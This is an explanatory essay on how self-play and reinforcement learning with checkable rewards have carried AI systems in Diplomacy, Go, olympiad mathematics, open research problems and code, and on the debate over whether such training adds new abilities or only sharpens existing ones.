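Tree search also assumes that players take turns and can see the whole board. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and war in Europe, all players reveal their orders at once, and opponents can exploit a predictable player. Programs for Diplomacy therefore look one turn ahead and compute a balanced mix of moves for each player.

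Self-play also gives the program an opponent that is always about as strong as it is, so it wins about half its games. If it started out playing random moves against a professional, it would lose every game and learn as little as a language model that fails every attempt at a problem.

But two equally matched beginners may never find good strategies if there are too many possible moves. The real-time war game StarCraft II has many because a player directs many units at once. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster level in 2019 after starting from human replays. Its training also included a KL penalty for moving away from human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says this penalty served mainly to help the program explore and learn from fewer games. Human play in effect guided AlphaStar's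 search, as the text a language model first learns from guides the model's.

A program can learn a game without human data even when the number of possible moves is huge. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders each turn. DORA, a 2021 program by Bakhtin and colleagues, took promising sets of orders, changed the orders of a few neighboring units at random, and kept a change if it improved the expected result. It learned a two-player version of the game this way without any human games. In 26 games against top players, who had been free to practice against it, DORA averaged 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck.

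### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

When DORA learned the full seven-player game, it did much worse against unfamiliar players. These experiments used "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages and have to coordinate through their moves. Seven equal players would each average 14.3% of the points. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, averaged 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six copies of DORA averaged only 1.1%.

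The likely explanation is that the programs had learned different conventions. One unit can support another's attack only if their orders match exactly, so allies who expect different attacks both waste their turn. Each set of conventions can work well among players who share it. When the researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, one copy of either version averaged only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. If DORA had found the best way to play and the human-based programs had not, the two versions should have played well together.

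This problem does not arise when two players have directly opposed interests. If such a game is balanced, an ideal self-play procedure converges on a strategy that will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so the program does not need to know how people play. Bakhtin and colleagues explain in the 2022 paper that this guarantee fails when a game involves cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. They compare this to language, where programs that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

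Diplodocus, the 2022 program, combined self-play with imitation. It estimated what other players would do by assuming that they wanted to win but also stayed near a policy copied from human games. It modeled this with a KL penalty like the one used for language models, and varied the penalty's weight to represent players who followed human habits more or less closely. Diplodocus itself played with a low weight, so it was freer to depart from those habits than it assumed other players were.

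The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Over 50 games each, DORA's average score was 13%, and the better of two Diplodocus versions averaged 27%. That version ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its advantage over DORA is clear. The human games contained information that no amount of self-play could recover, because the score depended on how people behave.

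### How Go programs lose to weak opponents

Because Go has two opposed players, an ideal training procedure is guaranteed to protect its programs from this problem, but real training visits only a tiny fraction of possible positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. They trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

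Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, stones that human players would agree to remove can still keep an area from counting as the opponent's territory, and KataGo ended the game with such stones on the board. A simple rule against early passes stopped the attack completely.

Training against the corrected program produced a more serious attack. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and detected the danger only when it was too late, often one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits,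 which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Amateur players, however, could beat the attacker. It was a poor Go player that had learned to exploit one opponent, KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer versions of this defense and two others, and new attackers beat all three. The second defense alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer,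 the type of network behind most language models.

| Defense | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All five win rates are for variations of the ring attack. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The defenses did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

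The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face the positions it misjudges, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. Similarly, in Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program that won 90.5% of its games against the two-player version of DORA. However, hidden simultaneous moves make any fixed strategy easier to exploit in Diplomacy than in Go.

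Human players probably have blind spots too, but nobody can search for them by playing millions of games against a fixed copy of a professional, so comparing KataGo with humans is somewhat unfair to it. Still, people can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after training on many examples. Beating every human in normal play shows that a program is strong in the positions those games reach, but it is much weaker evidence of strength in positions that a determined opponent can create.

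### What people learned from the programs

Professional players began studying AlphaGo's games soon after its first matches. Mok Jin-seok, who directed South Korea's national Go team, said in 2017 that players were already imitating earlier versions of AlphaGo and creating new ideas from them. Many amateurs and professionals later trained against KataGo and used it for analysis. This is good evidence that people found the programs' ideas worth adopting, though imitation alone doesn't show that they became better players as a result.

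The ring attack is a more direct test. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Apparently no one had exploited this weakness before, even though KataGo had been in public use for years. Once the attacker's games were available, other people used the strategy to beat KataGo and several other leading programs.

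## How far has it gone in mathematics and programming?

A Go program can count the score when a game ends. Programs can also check results in mathematics and programming, though some checks cover much more than others. A proof checker examines every step of a proof, while an answer key covers only the final answer. Running code shows only what it does on the inputs tested.

### Proofs as a one-player game

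Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. One tactic starts a proof by induction, for example, and another simplifies an equation. After each tactic, Lean lists what still has to be proved, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. Proving a theorem is therefore like a one-player game in which the moves are tactics and Lean enforces the rules.

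AlphaProof plays this game with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Google DeepMind announced it in 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The system combines a pretrained language model with a search over possible proof steps (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Every proof that Lean accepts goes back into training.

The search differs from the one for Go because some tactics split a proof into several parts that all need proving, whereas a Go player needs only one good move in each position. Induction, for instance, requires proving both a first case and a step from each case to the next. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser, explains that the search scores such a split by its hardest part, so a split with one trivial part and one nearly hopeless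 part counts as nearly hopeless.

Training also required far more problems than people had written in Lean. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, and used it to turn about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025). The statements had no proofs, so AlphaProof had to prove or disprove them itself. Automatic translation makes mistakes, but a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement. It may be trivial or false, and it differs from the intended problem, but AlphaProof can still practice on it because Lean still checks the proof correctly.

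For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the competition. It generated variations of each problem, trained on the proofs it found for them, and repeated this until it found a full solution. The system might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, or only for numbers below some limit, according to an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind that Rute (2024) relayed in a forum for Lean users. Some of these variations are easy enough to solve, so the model has successes to learn from even when every attempt at the original fails.

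The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition for high-school students, has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

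People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. Contestants had nine hours in total, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. The announcement does not give the number of chips, so the total computation could have been very large.

The two systems clearly outscored the average contestant, though with much more time, and did not match the best. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped mark the solutions, called one construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". But the people who set olympiad problems already know how to solve them, so a correct solution is not in itself a discovery. The days of extra training suggest that AlphaProof also went beyond its starting model. Confirming this would require giving the earlier model the same amount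 of computation, all of it used for search.

### Learning from an answer key

Few mathematics problems have been translated into Lean, but many come with an answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how far a model could get with little more than those answers. Developers had usually trained a model on worked solutions before scoring its attempts, but the researchers skipped that step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

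Researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large language model, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. They then trained it with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. A program gave the model points for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. It did not score the reasoning itself. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

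The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. In the first version of the paper, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the version in *Nature* gives 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 questions.

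During training, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, although nobody rewarded length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Some of the improvement therefore comes from more computation per answer, but the model learned to use that computation through training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution, which is unsurprising because a correct answer earned the same score however the model reached it. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first trained on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that people had cleaned up. They also added a score for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. Later stages used about 800,000 more examples, many of them the model's own correct solutions, as well as learned graders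 that scored general helpfulness. The researchers brought demonstrations back mainly to make the model readable and useful for other tasks, since R1-Zero had already learned to solve hard problems without them.

R1-Zero did better on the AIME than the average human contestant. The exam can't show whether it surpassed the best people, because the strongest contestants get nearly everything right. Its solutions weren't discoveries either, since the answers were already known. R1-Zero greatly improved on the starting model's single-attempt score of 15.6%, but that doesn't show how many of these problems the starting model could have solved with more attempts.

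### Letting the model set the problems

AlphaProof and R1-Zero depended on problems that people had written. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a language model that writes its own small programming tasks and solves them. A program that runs Python code checks the results.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever one is missing. Suppose a program reverses a word and appends its length, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". In a deduction task, the model gets the program and "cat" and has to predict "tac3". In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output "god3" and has to find an input that produces it, such as "dog". In an induction task, it gets several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

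To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. The checker runs the program and rejects it if it fails, does something unsafe or gives different outputs on different runs. The run also produces the correct output, so nobody has to supply it. For an induction task, the model takes an existing program and generates new inputs and a description.

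Training also rewards the model for proposing useful tasks, since it could otherwise fill its training with trivial ones. A proposal earns 0 if all or none of the model's attempts at the task succeed, and 1 minus the success rate otherwise. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The highest-scoring proposals are therefore very hard but still solvable, which suits a method that learns by comparing successes with failures.

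A 7-billion-parameter code model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved its average score on programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training tasks were all about code. This suggests that practice working through programs helped with mathematical reasoning, though a higher average score doesn't establish a new ability.

"Zero" refers to the training tasks. The algorithm requires a pretrained language model, which has already learned a great deal of mathematics and code from people's writing. People also chose the programming language and designed the three kinds of task.

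### From olympiads to open problems

In July 2025, OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, a gold-medal result that the company mentions in its *First Proof submissions*. Google also reached gold with a version of Gemini. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that Gemini had extra thinking time, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on olympiad problems. Both models wrote ordinary mathematical proofs that people had to mark. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic instead posted formal proofs, written in Lean, for five of the problems.

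By 2026, more developers were reporting such scores. In *MaxProof*, the Chinese company MiniMax reports that its M3 model scored above the gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad. M3 used a learned grader to judge proofs, as did DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier gold-level model that anyone could download. These are the developers' own results. Dozens of students win gold each year, so reaching that level does not mean outdoing the best of them.

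Competitions can no longer measure how far the strongest models have gone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI moved to a larger set of research problems because its models were scoring close to the maximum on its existing mathematics tests. A correct solution to an open problem is a stronger result than a competition gold medal because no person is known to have solved the problem before.

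The best-checked example dates from May 2026. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit as n increases. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper.

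This result fits the third meaning of "beyond", a solution that no person had found. The model also did better on this one problem than the specialists who had tried it, although the model and the specialists had never competed under agreed conditions.

In August, OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of its GPT-6 Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people worked with the model to write up the arguments, and that the model then translated each one into Lean. As noze points out, a reader who trusts Lean can check twelve formal statements instead of reading 249 pages of proofs. A person still has to read those statements, but at the time only AI agents had reviewed them.

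### The October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Some claim to solve famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Another manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8.

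OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The three withdrawals are a small share of the total, but they reflect only errors found in the first day.

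Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The rest depend on people checking the arguments, and some manuscripts are very hard to read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An outside advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but has not endorsed the results.

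Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the problem people wanted solved and that the written paper contains the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. They found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

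On October 26, OpenAI claimed three more results. It published two for experts to examine: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third claim was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of physicists at first withheld the 1,147-page proof but released it after criticism.

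The dispute here is mainly about the statement that was proved. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem does not accept without other properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its objection is specific. If the objection is correct, the existence part of the prize problem would still be open even if Lean verified every line of the proof.

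The unit-distance result is therefore much better evidence of discovery than the number of manuscripts. Many of the October results may well be discoveries too, especially those with Lean proofs, but someone has to check what each one states and whether it is new.

### How much comes from scored attempts?

Several things could contribute to results like these: useful methods the model learned from human writing before any of its attempts were scored, training on scored attempts, an enormous amount of computation on each problem, and people picking out its best work. To separate the first two, researchers would have to compare the model before and after training on scored attempts, using the same problems and the same amount of computation.

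Developers rarely publish such a comparison. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team attributes its 2025 result to reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's later claim that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training. The speed suggests that training mattered, but nobody outside the company can tell how much without results for the model from before that month.

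More is known about how much computation the models use when they are run. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, an OpenAI researcher said that the 2025 olympiad model thought for hours, while an earlier reasoning model had thought for seconds. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of the company's chatbot. The Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours, plus 17 for formalization and checking. These figures are hard to compare because the amount of computation in an hour can vary widely with the number of copies of a model running at once.

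Selection makes the figures even harder to interpret. The October manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems. Even if each of the 372 families had come from a different problem, fewer than one problem in ten would have produced a published result. That would still be remarkable for open research problems, but the success rate depends on how hard the problems were. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) raised the same issue about the ten August results, which came without a count of failures.

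People can also help choose among attempts. In early 2026, mathematicians set an exam called First Proof, made up of research problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI said that for some of the problems, a person had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit. It said that nearly every manuscript in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

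The origin of the ideas can also be disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it.

Some human contribution remained in every one of these systems:

| System | Human material it used |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Pretraining data, earlier formal proofs, about a million problems, hand translation of the 2024 olympiad problems |
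| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining text, problems with answer keys or tests, instructions to reason before answering |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same kinds of material, plus examples of readable reasoning and data for general tasks |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text and code, the Python language, three kinds of task |
| Gemini at the 2025 olympiad | Pretraining text, solutions to earlier problems, general advice |
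| OpenAI's October 2026 model | Training data not disclosed, human editing of at least one manuscript |

The source of OpenAI's October problems is also unclear. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model posed its own problems in research mathematics, as the model in *Absolute Zero* did with small programs.

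DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to isolating the effect of training on scored attempts, because Guo and colleagues tested the same model before and after this training and added no worked solutions in between. But they acknowledge that some web pages in its pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have picked up reasoning from other AI systems before it began training on scored attempts.

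### Training without any human data

Researchers can remove the influence of pretraining text only by starting from an untrained network. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, using two small language models whose parameters began as random numbers. One model, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language. When run, each program produces a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store text, images and sound. The other model, the learner, is trained to predict each byte from the ones before it.

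Only the generator learns from scores. The learner imitates the output of programs instead of human writing, so the generator has to find programs whose output is worth imitating.

Rewarding it for sequences that the learner finds hard to predict would not work, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything and contain nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead scored each sequence by how well it fitted the progress the learner was already making:

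score = | g · P(θ_half − θ_now) |

Here θ_now is the learner's current parameters, and θ_half is their values halfway through the training so far. The vector g is the gradient of the learner's prediction error on the new sequence, and P rescales the change in each parameter as the training algorithm does. If the learner has already mastered a sequence, g is close to zero and the score is low. If the sequence is mostly noise, g tends to point in a direction unrelated to what the learner has been learning, so the score is also low. Sequences that extend patterns the learner has begun to pick up score high.

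The generator soon produced programs with recognizable mathematical patterns. By round 512, it had written one for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers estimate that choosing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds to find one. Without further training, the learner could also reverse a string of characters almost perfectly after seeing enough examples.

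The main test was whether the learner could predict real data it had never trained on, including web text, images, music and speech. Its error fell steadily as the researchers used more computation. For web text, the fitted curve implies that ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the error that can still be removed. The learner improved much more slowly when it trained on randomly chosen programs, so the generator's choices mattered. Sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

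The experiment still depended on some human choices. Cowsik and colleagues designed the programming language, tried several scoring rules before settling on this one, and used web text and DNA data to choose training settings. But neither model trained on that data, so this is a much cleaner test than starting from a pretrained model.

The study tested prediction and simple patterns, which are much more basic than solving olympiad problems, and did not test mathematical proofs or useful programs. Its models had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the *Absolute Zero* model. The researchers also acknowledge that self-play cannot supply facts about a particular world, which have to come from contact with that world.

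Self-play might therefore be more useful as preparation for human data than as a replacement for it. A self-play learner that was then trained on recordings of everyday sounds needed 320 million tokens to finish training, compared with 496 million for a network that started from random parameters. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These totals exclude the self-play, and the difference in prediction error had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

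## Does it add abilities the starting model lacked?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME may mean that it learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers call the second kind of gain sharpening. If training on scored attempts only sharpens a model, what the model learned from human text limits what it can do, however long the training runs.

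Researchers usually test for this by comparing pass@k before and after training.

### Giving the starting model more attempts

Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 for a wide range of open models. For mathematics, they mainly used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Other researchers had trained a version of each with GRPO on school and competition problems, giving points only for correct answers. The starting and trained versions got the same prompts and limit of 16,384 tokens per response. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to the AIME.

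The trained models did better on a single attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them in pass@k scores. On Minerva, a test set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began with a lead of nearly 30% on the AIME and eventually lost it. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming and on problems with diagrams, although those starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

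A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. On average, it solves 5% of them with one attempt each (pass@1) and 99.9% with 128 attempts each (pass@128). If training makes the model solve 80 of those problems every time and the other 20 never, it scores 80% however many attempts it gets.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. On Minerva, training the 7-billion-parameter model increased both the number of problems it solved nearly every time and the number it never solved, while reducing the number it solved 10% or 20% of the time. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Those 20 included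 one that the starting model had missed, but a single exception could easily be luck.

### How much training narrows a model

To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The figures below are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
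|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one percentage point. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over the same steps, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. So most of the drop in pass@256 came when the model was improving mainly on problems it had already practiced, which suggests that overfitting to a small training set was partly responsible.

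The losses also varied with the algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six, and one, REINFORCE++, scored slightly higher than the starting model at pass@256 on all three problem sets. Its advantage was at most 0.6 points, too small to count as a new ability, but it shows that pass@256 doesn't have to fall. MATH500, one of the three sets, left little room for improvement because the starting model already solved 96.2% of it in 256 attempts.

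The narrowing may occur because a trained model's attempts resemble one another, so extra attempts add less. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@128 a little, although that run was shorter.

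The best of the six algorithms solved about 28% of new problems on one attempt, while the starting model solved 69% within 256 attempts. Sharpening the starting model's existing abilities could therefore still improve single-attempt results a lot.

### Are the solutions themselves new?

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also looked at the solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model:

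perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token) )

Here T is the number of tokens, and p(token) is the probability the model assigns to each token based on the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a coin toss.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random, collected 16 responses to each from the starting model and 16 from the trained one, and computed the perplexity of every response under the starting model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the starting model's own responses, which means they were typical of what the starting model would write. The researchers concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting model.

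Results from two problems are very little evidence for such a general claim. Perplexity also averages over every token, so it can miss the most important part of a solution. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one idea, and the starting model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%. The test shows that the trained model's solutions read much like text the starting model would write, but they could still contain a step the starting model would almost never take.

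Yue and colleagues compared learning from scored attempts with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its pass@k stayed well above the starting model's, even when each model got many attempts per problem. This shows that pass@k can detect new abilities and that a model of this size can gain them.

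But DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in this distillation, learned partly from scored attempts and partly from the text used to train its own, much larger starting model. The comparison doesn't show which of these produced the methods that the smaller model copied.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A single random guess on an AIME problem is unlikely to be correct, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer. Although language models don't guess at random, a correct final answer is weaker evidence that a model can solve the problem when it gets hundreds of attempts.

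Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made this objection to the pass@k results. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, named after the "chain of thought" (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

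There were too many solutions for people to read, so the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek to judge the reasoning in each one several times. They counted a solution as sound under three rules: if any verdict was favorable, if most were, or if all were.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained on scored attempts. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but by the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the starting model's training data predates the exam, so the model can't have memorized the answers. The difference was small on two easier test sets because the starting model soon found sound solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

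If the judge sometimes accepts faulty reasoning, the true gap would be larger than the measured one, because the starting model produces more faulty reasoning. The trained model may benefit if the judge also rejects sound solutions because they are terse or badly laid out. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found them reliable.

Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand, including those to school word problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model had one to 23 of its 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Of the seven very hard problems that the starting model had then solved, five had a sound solution, one did not, and one was unclear.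 The trained model had a sound solution to four of six.

These checks show that some of the starting model's rare successes are not luck, but they cover only a handful of AIME problems. Their results don't fit easily with the persistent gap that Wen and colleagues found, since both methods count a problem as solved if a single attempt is sound. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, though, because their starting models differed in size and one used human judges while the other used a model.

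Lucky answers are less of a problem in programming, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found that starting models caught up on programming problems too. But Wen and colleagues cite a result in which AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained on scored attempts, kept its lead on a recent set of programming problems. Lucky answers therefore explain only part of the dispute.

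### Why an answer key can improve reasoning

An answer key ignores the reasoning, so it may seem odd that training against one would make the reasoning better. Wen and colleagues offer a short proof. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the probability that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With GRPO and a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

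sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If α is larger than β, sound reasoning becomes more likely on average.

Suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly, and sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time (α) while unsound ones do so 10% of the time (β). The model is then right 26% of the time, and the standard deviation of its scores (σ) is 0.44. Sound attempts have an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. An unsound attempt that reaches the right answer still becomes more probable, but this happens too rarely to stop unsound reasoning from becoming less probable overall.

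The proof requires the group to contain both right and wrong answers, so it applies only to problems the model can already answer, at least by luck. It doesn't show that training can produce a kind of reasoning the model never uses. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption about α and β can fail. If a model's bad habit happens to give the right answers, training reinforces it.

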